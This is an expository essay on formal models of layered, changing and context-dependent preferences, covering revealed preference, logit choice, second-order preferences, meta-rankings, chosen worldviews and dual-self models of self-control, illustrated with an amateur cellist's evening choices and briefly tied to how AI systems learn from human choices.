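# Formal models of layered, changing and context-dependent preferences, and their use in AI alignment

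## The standard model of preference and three ways to depart from it

In economics, philosophy and decision theory, a person prefers one thing to another when she would rather have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It therefore differs from a claim that one thing is better than another in some impersonal sense, which is not subjective, and from liking a thing, which is not comparative. The standard theory of choice assumes that each person has one ranking of everything she might choose, that the ranking does not change, and that her choices follow it.

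People do not obviously fit the standard model. They make and break resolutions, lose old tastes and acquire new ones, and may answer the same question differently when its wording changes. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have responded with models that each change part of the standard one, so that a person has several rankings at once, a ranking that changes over time, or a ranking that depends on the circumstances of the choice.

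### One ranking and its numbers

Ruth, an amateur cellist, has a free evening. She can practise (p), go for a walk (w) or watch short videos on her phone (v). Her preference relation is the list of all true statements of the form x ≽ y, which means "x is at least as good as y for Ruth". If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, she strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, she is indifferent between them.

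The standard theory imposes two conditions on this list. Completeness requires that Ruth can compare any two options, so at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. With three options, each of the three pairs can go either way or tie, so there are 27 complete ways to fill in the comparisons, and only 13 are transitive.

Completeness and transitivity both have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four. Some comparisons may also have no answer, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Critics of transitivity cite the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring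 cups, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer trades her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, leaving her with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she keeps paying however much she has already lost, but a real collector might well refuse. It gives a reason to think that cyclic preferences are bad to have, but doesn't show that nobody has them.

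If Ruth's preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function u can represent them by assigning each option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite set of options, we can let u(x) be the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. If Ruth has p ≻ w ≻ v, then u(p) = 3, u(w) = 2 and u(v) = 1. This method works because her preferences are transitive. If x ≽ y, then x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y).

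The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would represent Ruth just as well. Only the order of the numbers carries information, so we can't infer from them that she likes practising three times as much as videos. Earlier economists had used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued at the start of the twentieth century that nobody could measure this quantity accurately and that social scientists should make do with the order. Later theorists recovered some information about how strong preferences are by looking at preferences between gambles, but they too started from the preferences and used numbers to describe them.

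When the set of options is infinite, one more condition is needed to guarantee that a utility function exists. This condition is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking between nearly identical options. Suppose Ruth cares about minutes of practice above everything and uses minutes of sleep only to break ties. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures 1-2* include the theorem that no utility function can represent such a lexicographic ranking when both quantities vary continuously. Each level of practice would need its own stretch of the number line, and there are too many levels for the stretches to fit without overlapping.

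### From choices back to the ranking

An observer sees only what Ruth does and must infer her ranking from it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but revealed preference theory, the mathematics that grew out of his proposal, became the standard link between behaviour and utility.

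The theory describes behaviour with a choice function C. For each set A of available options, C(A) contains the one or more options in A that the person is willing to choose. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires these choices to be consistent across sets. Suppose x and y are both available in A and in B. If x is in C(A) and y is in C(B), then x must also be in C(B). For example, if Ruth is willing to choose practice when videos are also available, she cannot accept videos but reject practice from another set that contains both.

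Choices from a finite set of options satisfy this axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking generates them. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) credits this result to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. To prove it, define x ≽ y to mean that Ruth is willing to take x from the pair {x, y}. She is always willing to take something, so the relation is complete. Now suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and offer her all three. If she accepts z, the axiom requires her to accept y, because she accepts y when the choice is between y and z. If she accepts y, she must accept x for the same reason. So x is always among her acceptable picks from the three, and the axiom does not let her reject x in favour of z when y is removed. Therefore x ≽ z, and the relation is transitive. A similar step shows that the options she accepts from larger sets are exactly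 the top-ranked ones.

Schenone distinguishes two effects of the axiom. It ensures that the relation built from pairs is a proper ranking, and that this ranking predicts choices from larger sets. Either property can fail while the other holds. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper chooses apples over bananas, kiwis or dates in every pairwise choice, and never chooses dates over anything. Her pairwise choices form a proper ranking with dates at the bottom. But when offered all four fruits, she is willing to take apples or dates, which the ranking does not predict.

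An older example, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, shows why someone might behave this way. A diner offered chicken or steak tartare chooses the chicken. When the menu also lists frog legs, he chooses the steak tartare, because a kitchen that serves frog legs can probably be trusted with raw beef. His choices between pairs of dishes may be perfectly consistent, so an analyst who offers people only pairs will miss this effect.

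The theorem also requires more data than anyone has. It assumes that we observe choices from every possible set, including ties, whereas a real record contains a limited number of choices, with one option picked in each. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, note that complete indifference is then compatible with any behaviour, because an indifferent person might pick anything. The analyst therefore has to restrict the preferences under consideration to learn much from the data. Their main restriction is that close to any two options x and y with x ≽ y there are options x′ and y′ with x′ strictly better than y′. Under this restriction and some technical conditions, they prove that preferences fitted to a growing set of pairwise choices converge to the person's true preference. The proof assumes that the person has a single true preference, which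 stays fixed throughout the experiment.

If Ruth's choices satisfy the weak axiom, an observer can treat her as if she were maximising one ranking. Whether she has a ranking in her head is a separate and contested question. Some economists hold that preferences are just patterns in choice, while critics reply that choices also depend on beliefs. If Ruth practises tonight because she wrongly thinks her recital is tomorrow, her choice is weaker evidence of how she values an evening of practice than it seems.

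### Choices with noise

Even a person with settled tastes does not always make the same choice, and a single stray choice can violate the weak axiom. Random utility models allow for this by giving each option x a utility U(x) = V(x) + ε(x), where V(x) is the systematic part and ε(x) is a random shock. On each occasion, the person chooses the option with the highest U(x).

The chance of each choice depends on how the shocks are distributed. If they are independent draws from a particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme value distribution, the result is the logit formula, which PrefGraph's *Stochastic Choice*, a documentation page for choice-analysis software, gives in this form:

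P(x | A) = exp(V(x)) / Σ exp(V(y)), with the sum running over every option y in A.

For two options, only the difference in V matters. If V(p) and V(v) are equal, Ruth practises on half her evenings. If V(p) is higher by 1, 2 or 3, the share rises to about 73, 88 or 95 per cent respectively. The size of a utility difference now has a meaning, which it lacked in the ordinal theory, but only relative to the noise. Doubling every V has the same effect on choice as halving the spread of the shocks.

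The shocks can represent differences in taste between people or mistakes by one person, and either can produce the same choice percentages. Daniel McFadden, who built the logit model for applied economics from earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, used the first interpretation in ACCESS Magazine. He explained that people's tastes vary, so they switch from one alternative to another at different points as costs change. Chambers and colleagues use the second in the statistical half of their paper, where they model one person who makes mistakes but picks the option she prefers more than half the time.

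Logit has a known defect, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose Ruth splits her evenings equally between the cello and a video app, and a second app appears with exactly the same clips. Logit then gives each option a third of her evenings, so her predicted practice drops from one evening in two to one in three because of a duplicate. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed an alternative that allows for correlation between options but requires more computation.

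Logit is still used, largely because it is easy to compute. Several models in later sections use it to turn utilities into choice probabilities. Developers also commonly use its two-option version to fit reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training, to people's choices between two answers.

### Layer, time and context

The choice function C takes one input, the set of available options. This input does not include the date, Ruth's state of mind or what is on her screen, because the standard theory represents each person's preferences as a single fixed ranking of outcomes. We can call this the theory's representational commitment. Each family of alternatives relaxes it by adding an index to u.

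In a layered model, Ruth has several utility functions at the same time, u_k(x), where k might stand for an urge or a considered goal. A milder version occurs in any decision with several aspects. Someone choosing a design for a building, for example, may rank the candidates one way by cost and another way by beauty, and must combine the rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Steedman and Krause (1986) that no rule for combining them meets four conditions that seem plausible and also produces a complete and transitive overall ranking. A person can have complete and transitive preferences within each layer and still lack them overall.

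A model of change over time gives a person one utility function at each date, u_t(x). Researchers have explained changes in u_t by habit, parents and imitation of other people, among other influences. Sceptics answer that her underlying preferences stay fixed and only something more superficial changes, such as her information. Present bias, an extra weight on whatever is immediate, also belongs here, since it makes a plan lose its appeal when the time comes to carry it out.

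Context-dependent models use u_z(x), where z records features of the choice situation, such as the other options or the wording of the question. The encyclopedia's example is a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing. One could fairly object that "the last apple" and "an apple" are different outcomes, and that Erna has one stable ranking over properly described outcomes. But if the analyst may redescribe the outcome whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no behaviour can violate the weak axiom, and the theory no longer predicts anything.

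### One reversal, several explanations

Ruth decides at nine in the morning to spend the evening practising and writes it in her diary, but at eight in the evening she watches videos instead. The table gives a version of each model that fits this behaviour.

| Model | Nine in the morning | Eight in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, u_k | Her goal decides: p = 2, v = 1 | Her urge decides: p = 1, v = 2 |
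| Time, u_t | Her morning ranking: p = 2, v = 1 | Her evening ranking: p = 1, v = 2 |
| Context, u_z | Diary open, phone in a drawer: p = 2, v = 1 | Phone in hand, a clip playing: p = 1, v = 2 |

The numbers are the same in every row because morning and evening differ in date, in circumstances and perhaps in which part of Ruth is in charge. An analyst can therefore attribute the change to any of these indices. Noise could also produce the same pattern without any change in Ruth's preferences. If V(p) exceeds V(v) by 1 all day and the shocks at the two moments are independent, the logit probability that she plans to practise and then watches videos in the evening is 0.73 × 0.27, or about one day in five.

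The three models differ on facts that the record does not contain. Under the layered model, Ruth still wants to practise, in one sense, while the videos play. Under the time model, she does not want to practise until her ranking shifts back. Under the context model, she would have practised at eight as well if the phone had been in the drawer. More observations can therefore help. Someone could move the phone while keeping the time of day the same, or see whether Ruth will pay in the morning to lock it. But these tests are less decisive than they look, because a layered model also needs a rule for which layer determines her choice, and that rule may depend on the hour or on the phone. An analyst who has only choice data and can assign the indices freely may never have to reject any of the three models.

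An AI system that learns from choices must adopt a model of this kind, explicitly or by default. The model determines whether the system treats Ruth's evening of videos as what she wants, as a lapse, or as an effect of the screen in front of her. If the system also selects the videos, it can change the choices it later learns from.

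## Preferences about one's own preferences

In the layered model, Ruth's goal and her urge rank the evening's options differently, and some rule determines whether she acts on the goal or the urge. While watching videos, she may also wish that she preferred to practise. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or to act on.

### Two rankings in one person

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an early formal account of a person with two preference rankings. Her subjective preferences are her ordinary ones, and her ethical preferences are those she has when she makes herself take an impartial view. Harsanyi modelled this view as a gamble in which she imagines an equal chance of being any of the people her choice affects, and ranks each option by its average utility across them.

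Suppose Ruth's neighbour Tom can hear the cello through the wall. Practising gives Ruth a utility of 3 and Tom 0, a walk gives each of them 2, and videos give Ruth 1 and Tom 2. Ruth's subjective ranking puts practice first. The average utility is 1.5 for practising, 2 for the walk and 1.5 for videos, so her ethical ranking puts the walk first. This result requires adding Ruth's utilities to Tom's, which makes no sense if utility records only the order of each person's options.

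Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, count Harsanyi's ethical preferences among second-order preferences. But Harsanyi's two rankings both rank ways to spend the evening, and Ruth could have both without any view about which ranking she would rather act on.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about such views in 1971. In his terms, Ruth has a first-order desire if she wants to watch videos, and a second-order desire if she wants to want to practise. Frankfurt also noticed that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He thought a creature without second-order volitions would not be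 a person in the full sense.

Richard Jeffrey put the idea into decision theory in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). His example was a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. For Ruth at eight in the evening, this becomes:

v ≻ p, and (p ≻ v) ≻ (v ≻ p).

These two statements are consistent, because the first compares evenings and the second compares preferences Ruth could have. Jeffrey could represent both without new mathematics. In his version of decision theory, people have preferences between propositions, which are statements that may be true or false, and "Ruth prefers practising to videos" is a proposition.

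### Ranking whole rankings

Jeffrey's smoker compares one preference with its opposite. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) extended the comparison to complete rankings. Sen complained that economists gave a person one ordering and expected it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices, and he wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

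Sen contrasted two reasons for departing from self-interest. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes Ruth feel worse, so helping him also helps her. With what Sen called commitment, she acts because she thinks something is wrong, even at a cost to her own welfare. (Economists also use "commitment" for restricting one's own later choices, which is a different matter.) Sen argued that a single ranking could not accommodate action on principle, and proposed a meta-ranking, a ranking of preference rankings. Here are three candidates for Ruth's evening:

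| Ranking | Order of the options | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | p ≻ w ≻ v | Her ambition as a cellist |
| R2 | w ≻ p ≻ v | Her concern for her health |
| R3 | v ≻ w ≻ p | Her urge at eight in the evening |

Suppose her meta-ranking puts R1 above R2 and R2 above R3. If she knew only that R1 was her ideal, she could say that acting on R3 falls short of it. With the meta-ranking, she can also say that acting on R2 would be better than acting on R3, which is useful if she can't bring herself to act on R1. Even an incomplete meta-ranking helps. If she could not decide between R1 and R2 but put both above R3, she would still know that videos should come last.

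To determine what she does tonight, we need a rule in addition to the meta-ranking, for example that she acts on the highest of the three rankings she has the willpower to follow.

Sen left open what makes one ranking better than another. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) describes the philosopher Sören Halldén's 1980 answer, which is that the value of preferring x to y is the difference in utility between x and y. In the example, a patient prefers both orange juice and grape juice to water, and water to petrol. Brain surgery will leave him unable to tell either water from petrol or orange juice from grape juice, and the surgeon asks which distinction he would rather keep. He obviously keeps the one between water and petrol. Halldén's rule only covers preferences that the patient already has and approves of, so it can't represent Ruth's wish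 for a preference she lacks.

Meta-rankings are also hard to observe. Three options can be strictly ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can themselves be strictly ranked in 720 ways. One evening's choice shows at most which option was top in the ranking Ruth acted on. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2024) reworks the axioms of revealed preference to fit Sen's critique, but an analyst who wants to know Ruth's meta-ranking will probably have to ask her.

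### Why stop at the second order?

Ruth can have preferences about her meta-ranking too. She might think it vain to put her ambition above her health, and wish that she ranked R2 over R1. This would be a third-order preference, and she could have a fourth-order preference about that one. The 720 strict meta-rankings can themselves be ordered in 720! ways, a number with 1,747 digits. If Ruth's preference for practising counts as her own only because she has a second-order preference that approves of it, that second-order preference seems to need her approval at the third order, and so on without end.

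People seem to have some third-order preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people settle conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and how the issue is framed. Yet people also seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and the paper suggests that this desire can be seen as a third-order preference.

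One reply to the regress is that people have only so many levels of preference. Few of us have fifth-order preferences, and a model of Ruth needs only the levels she has. Frankfurt himself replied that a person can identify decisively with a desire. He later compared such a person to someone who has checked a sum and is satisfied with the answer. She could check it again, but she has no remaining doubt that would give her a reason to. Both replies explain how the sequence can end, but not why its last preference should overrule the others.

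A second-order preference is still a preference, and Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should win a conflict just because its object is another preference. Ruth may wish that she preferred practising only because her father used to call her lazy. In that case we could reasonably think that the evening of videos, rather than the wish, reflects what she wants.

Watson instead separated what a person values from what merely moves her. On his view, Ruth first judges that practising is the better way to spend the evening, and her wish to want to practise follows from that judgement. The important difference is between judging and craving, both of which can be about the evening itself. Ji summarises a related point about self-control from Alfred Mele, that someone who resists a slice of cake may be settling a conflict between two first-order desires, with no second-order desire involved.

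Defenders of second-order preferences can make a weaker claim. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes using them as extra information about what people identify with and who they wish to become. Franklin and colleagues likewise hold that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. They also doubt the popular solution of giving authority to whatever a person would prefer after calm reflection with full information. Choosing calm reflection as the standard already expresses a preference about preferences, and some people feel their true preferences emerge at emotional moments.

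I think Watson's objection succeeds against any rule that higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones. Ruth's second-order preferences are still evidence about what matters to her, but an analyst has to weigh them against her other preferences and consider how she came to have them.

### Which old comparisons give way

Haret and Wallner assume that new preference information has authority. In their model, a person must accept it, and the problem is how to adjust the rest of her ranking. They adapt the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, to preferences. They also take the idea of ranking preferences from Sen, but they rank the individual comparisons within one ranking rather than whole rankings.

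Add a fourth option, tidying the flat (t), and suppose Ruth starts with p ≻ w ≻ v ≻ t. Her direct comparisons are the three between neighbours, p ≻ w, w ≻ v and v ≻ t, and the rest follow by transitivity. She also holds some of these comparisons more firmly than others. Now her physiotherapist tells her that with her sore wrist even videos are better than practice, so v ≻ p. She can't just add this to her ranking, since p ≻ w ≻ v ≻ p is a cycle. The procedure has three steps here:

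1. Ruth accepts v ≻ p and keeps every old comparison that is not part of the cycle. All three other options therefore stay above tidying.
2. She takes the comparison in the cycle that she holds most firmly. Suppose this is w ≻ v. Adding it gives w ≻ v ≻ p, which has no cycle, so she keeps it.
3. She takes the next one, p ≻ w. Adding it would complete the cycle again, so she drops it.

Her new ranking is w ≻ v ≻ p ≻ t. If she had held p ≻ w more firmly than w ≻ v, she would have ended with v ≻ p ≻ w ≻ t. If she had held them equally firmly, the procedure would have dropped both, because it could not add them together. She would then have no view on how a walk compares with practice or videos.

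Haret and Wallner also set conditions that any sensible revision should meet. The new ranking must contain only the new information, direct comparisons from the old ranking and whatever follows from these. So Ruth can't respond to the physiotherapist by ranking videos above both practice and a walk while leaving those two uncompared, because neither she nor the physiotherapist ever ranked videos above a walk. She must also keep everything that is not in conflict. Two further conditions require her decisions about what to drop to be consistent across different pieces of new information.

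They prove that a person whose revisions meet these conditions behaves as if she were following a ranking of her comparisons. An observer can therefore infer this ranking from her revisions. If Ruth ends with w ≻ v ≻ p ≻ t, for example, she evidently holds w ≻ v more firmly than p ≻ w. The result resembles the theorem that a ranking can be recovered from choices that satisfy the weak axiom.

The inference can fail when several pieces of news arrive together. Suppose Ruth holds p ≻ w most firmly, then w ≻ v, and v ≻ t least firmly. If she learns only that tidying must come before practice, she keeps her two firmest comparisons, drops v ≻ t and ends with t ≻ p ≻ w ≻ v. If she learns at the same time that videos must come before practice, she can't keep both p ≻ w and w ≻ v, so she drops w ≻ v. That lets her keep v ≻ t, and she ends with v ≻ t ≻ p ≻ w. She has kept her weakest comparison after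 dropping a stronger one. Haret and Wallner show that their last two conditions hold only when the pieces of news are "coordinated", which rules out cases like this one.

### Choosing an outlook

Ruth might also change her preferences on purpose. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. In each period, a person does whatever is best according to her current worldview and also chooses her worldview for the next period.

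She could not make this choice if she judged each worldview only by its own standard or only by her present one, without saying which. The model therefore includes a weight λ between 0 and 1. Write α for her current worldview, α′ for the next one and x for what she will do under it. As the proofs of Bernheim and colleagues set it out, she values the next period at

(1 − λ)U(α′, x) + λU(α, x).

A low λ means that she mostly judges the future as her future self will judge it, which they call mindset flexibility. A high λ means that she judges it by her present standards. Suppose Ruth can have an ambitious or a relaxed outlook, with these utilities:

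| Outlook | Practising | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 8 | 2 |
| Relaxed | 3 | 6 |

If she is relaxed and stays relaxed, she watches videos and gets 6. If she becomes ambitious, she will practise, which is worth 8 by her new outlook and 3 by her old one, so she values the change at 8(1 − λ) + 3λ = 8 − 5λ. She changes only if λ is below 0.4. If she starts out ambitious, she always stays ambitious, because that gives 8 and becoming relaxed gives 6 − 4λ. So when λ is 0.5, two people with the same options and flexibility can keep opposite outlooks indefinitely.

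Bernheim and colleagues prove that this persistence holds more generally. If a person would value the best action under their current worldview less under any other worldview, they will keep their current one when λ is high enough. The result is different when one worldview makes everything feel better. Suppose being relaxed made even practising more pleasant. Even if she foresaw the outcome, Ruth might then become more relaxed in stages, practising all the while, until her outlook had shifted so far that she put the cello away.

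The model has an answer to the regress. Ruth judges outlooks by her present one and her next one, so she needs no third ranking to choose between them. Her flexibility, λ, is a fixed trait in the basic version, but a later proposition lets people choose it too, which again raises the question of what guides that choice.

A more serious difficulty is that the utilities must be comparable across outlooks. If we double both ambitious utilities, the ambitious ranking stays the same, but a relaxed Ruth now changes her outlook whenever λ is below about 0.77. Doubling would make no difference in the ordinal theory, but here it can determine which outlook she ends up with, and we could not infer the right utilities from her choices within each outlook.

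### Identity: a layer or one more taste?

People also practise the cello because they think of themselves as cellists. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton include this motive in a utility function in *Economics and Identity* (2000). A person's utility depends on her own actions, other people's actions and her identity payoff, *I*. This payoff depends on which social categories she belongs to, how well she fits them and whether people behave as those categories prescribe.

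Suppose Ruth gets 2 from practising and 4 from watching videos, but loses 3 if she spends the evening in a way that a serious cellist would not. Videos are then worth only 1 to her, so she practises. Other people's behaviour can also affect I. If the violist in her quartet stops practising, Ruth may feel that he has degraded something she cares about, and she may accept some loss to scold him.

*Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, models a different mechanism, in which people are unsure of their own deeper values and later infer them from what they did. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that she is a serious musician. Serious musicians practise on 80 per cent of evenings and others on 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, an evening of practice raises her estimate to 67 per cent, while an evening of videos lowers it to 25 per cent. If she likes to believe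 that she is serious, this difference of 42 percentage points gives her an extra reason to practise. If she had started out 95 per cent sure, the difference would be only 11 points. We should therefore expect people to work hardest at an identity when they are unsure of it. But if everyone practises for the sake of self-image, whether or not they are serious, practising is no longer good evidence of seriousness.

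One reason to model identity separately, rather than as one more thing Ruth likes, is that it can change while her other tastes stay the same. An observer who sees only her choices could explain them without identity, by assigning 2 to practising and 1 to videos. But her quartet might start to treat a day off as good professional practice, which would remove the loss of 3 without making the videos any funnier. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, if a teacher forced Ruth to practise, she would learn little about her values from doing so, and it should do little for her self-image. Researchers could test both predictions.

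Such tests could show that identity affects behaviour, but not that Ruth has two rankings. In the basic Akerlof and Kranton model, identity is one more argument of a single utility function. Ruth acts on the total and has no second ranking that could make her regret the result. Identity becomes a layer if Ruth can also choose which category to belong to, as Akerlof and Kranton sometimes allow, because she must then rank the utility functions that come with each category.

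The sceptic can say much the same about second-order preferences in general. Ji models a person who cares about the act of choosing, and values choosing x from a menu A at

V(x, A) = g(x) − g(r(A)),

where g represents the ranking she thinks she ought to have and r(A) is the option on the menu against which she measures her choice. If the menu never changes, g(r(A)) is a constant, and her choices are the same as those of someone who simply has g as her ordinary ranking. Jeffrey's smoker, who can only smoke or abstain, therefore can't reveal a second-order preference by what he does.

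Changing the menu of options can reveal such a preference. Let g be 3 for practising and 1 for videos, and let Ruth measure herself against the worst available option. Practising is then worth 2 if she could have watched videos instead, but 0 if the internet is down and practising is her only option, even though she spends the evening the same way. In Ji's own example, a person divides money with a stranger and takes pride in choosing a fair split over a selfish one. If he also gets an option that pays both of them more, the choice is obvious and the pride disappears, so he might prefer not to have that option.

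Choices of menus are still difficult to interpret, because people also care about the outcomes. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that choices alone are an unreliable guide to welfare when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety, and they combine choice data with people's reports of their well-being. Ji proposes an experiment that avoids menu choices. A participant sees how several candidates divided money in the past, picks one of them, and receives whatever that person decides to give him. He cares only about his own payment, but to get it he has to rank the candidates' preferences. This would test Ji's axioms directly. It would be less informative about Ruth, whose second-order preference is about herself and who is not choosing it for the money.

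## Several selves, temptation and the choice of menus

Economists have modelled the conflict between Ruth's goal and her urge in two ways. Some divide her into selves with different preferences and describe how those selves interact. Others give her a single ranking of menus, the sets of options from which she will choose later. If Ruth would pay in the morning to block her video app for the evening, she ranks the menu {practise} above the menu {practise, videos}.

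The standard theory can't explain such a payment. A person who knows what she will want, and will act on it, can ignore the options she doesn't want, so removing them can't help her.

### The planner and the doers

Thaler and Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981) compares a person to an organisation with one far-sighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers, one for each period. The doer in period t chooses spending c_t and gets utility Z_t(c_t), which always rises with spending. The planner cares about all the doers, through a function V(Z_1, …, Z_T), but does none of the spending. Since every doer draws on the same lifetime budget, the first one, if left alone, would borrow against all future income and leave nothing for the rest. Shefrin and Thaler had set out the details in a 1978 working paper with the same title.

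The planner can respond by imposing rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what the doer wants, for instance through guilt. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt can reduce a doer's desire to spend only by making its spending less enjoyable overall. Suppose Ruth has £100 for the month, and the doer in charge of the first fortnight gets utility ln(c) from spending £c. If guilt subtracts c/50, this doer stops at £50, where one more pound would add 1/50 in pleasure and 1/50 in guilt. Guilt has then lowered its utility by one unit. A prepaid card with a £50 limit would produce the same spending without that loss.

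Rules are therefore attractive, and people do adopt them. Christmas clubs, a kind of savings account, were popular for many years even though, unlike ordinary accounts, they paid no interest. Some students turn down subsidised loans at 3 per cent that they could put in a savings account for a guaranteed profit, which makes sense if they have a rule against borrowing. But rules can take a lot of effort to enforce, and it is hard to list every legitimate exception in advance. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who would interview loan applicants herself but makes an equally skilled employee follow a scoring formula, because the employee does not keep the profits. The owner therefore loses the information that an honest interview would have revealed.

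They also explain why a change in preferences is not enough to justify binding oneself. If at three in the afternoon a man always wants fish for dinner, but at dinner he always wants meat, knowing this does not tell him which to buy. By contrast, a diner who orders too much whenever he is hungry and can smell the kitchen would gain by ordering early, because he regards his afternoon judgement as the better one. The planner-doer model assumes that the planner's judgement is better by giving the planner authority over the doers. Because the model assumes this authority, it can't show that the planner deserves it, so Watson's question about why a higher-order preference should win applies here too.

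### One maximisation with a cost

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) model the conflict as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. The selves agree on how good the present is, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self moves first and chooses how much self-control to exert. Self-control changes the short-run self's preferences but lowers the utility of both. The short-run self then takes the action it now likes best.

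The short-run self's response is predictable, so the long-run self can work out the cheapest way to bring about each action. Fudenberg and Levine use this to prove that, under fairly general conditions, the equilibria of the game are the same as the solutions to a single maximisation problem. The person acts as if she were maximising her discounted utility minus a cost of self-control. In the simplest version, the cost of choosing x from menu A is proportional to the immediate pleasure she gives up:

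cost = γ × [max h(y) − h(x)], with the maximum taken over every option y in A.

Here h is immediate pleasure and γ measures how hard she finds self-control. Suppose practising gives Ruth a pleasure of 1 tonight and a benefit of 5 later, while videos give 3 tonight and nothing later. Practising is worth 6 − 2γ and videos are worth 3, so she practises if γ is below 1.5.

The model's predictions no longer depend on there being two selves, since one person with an unusual penalty in her utility function would behave in exactly the same way. Fudenberg and Levine accept that their model may describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. Its advantage is that economists can solve it with ordinary methods. With logarithmic utility, for example, a saver keeps a fraction δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of her wealth each period, where δ is her discount factor. If δ is 0.9, she spends 10 per cent of her wealth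 per period when γ is 0 and self-control carries no penalty, and about 18 per cent when γ is 1.

She can do better by planning her spending somewhere with nothing to buy. In a second version of the model, she decides at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. She takes the amount she wants to spend, spends all of it, and needs no self-control. If she unexpectedly receives a small sum in cash at the club, she spends that too, but she would have saved most of it if it had arrived in her bank account.

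This difference helps resolve a puzzle about risk posed by the economist Matthew Rabin. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. Under the standard theory, someone who would refuse this bet at every wealth level below $350,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when she has $340,000. Hardly anybody would refuse that larger bet. In the dual-self model, a person with $300 in her pocket and $300,000 in total wealth refuses the small bet because she judges it against her pocket money, but accepts the large one because she judges it against her total wealth.

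Fudenberg and Levine (2012) showed in *Timing and Self-Control* that their model's predictions depend too much on the exact timing of decisions, and even on whether the analyst adds periods in which nobody can act. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks a little way ahead.

### When resisting gets harder

The cost formula above is linear, so giving up twice as much pleasure doubles the cost. An experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin gives some reason to doubt this. They asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit. Of those with a seven-digit number, 63 per cent chose the cake, against 41 per cent of those with a two-digit number. When people chose between photographs of the desserts, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

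A linear cost can fit this result if memorising raises γ. But Fudenberg and Levine argue that if memorising uses up the resources needed for self-control, resisting a strong temptation should too. They therefore prefer a convex cost, which rises faster than the pleasure given up.

Convex costs have a consequence that linear ones do not. Suppose these are Ruth's options, and that the cost of self-control is the square of the pleasure she gives up:

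| Option | Value before the cost | Immediate pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Practise | 10 | 0 |
| Walk | 8 | 1 |
| Videos | 3 | 3 |

If Ruth can only practise or walk, practising is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and walking is worth 8, so she practises. When videos are also available, practising is worth 10 − 9 = 1, walking is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and videos are worth 3, so she compromises and walks. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though she chooses the option worth most to her both times. With a linear cost, adding videos would reduce the value of practising and walking by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

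A seller can exploit this. *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) studies a monopolist whose customers wrongly believe that they have no self-control problem. The most profitable contract for selling such a customer a given product can contain three offers. The first is bait, which he expects to choose when he signs. The second is so tempting that he later finds it too hard to stick with the bait, so he buys the third, a compromise at an inflated price. Nobody buys the tempting offer, but removing it would reduce the seller's profit whenever the cost of self-control is strictly convex.

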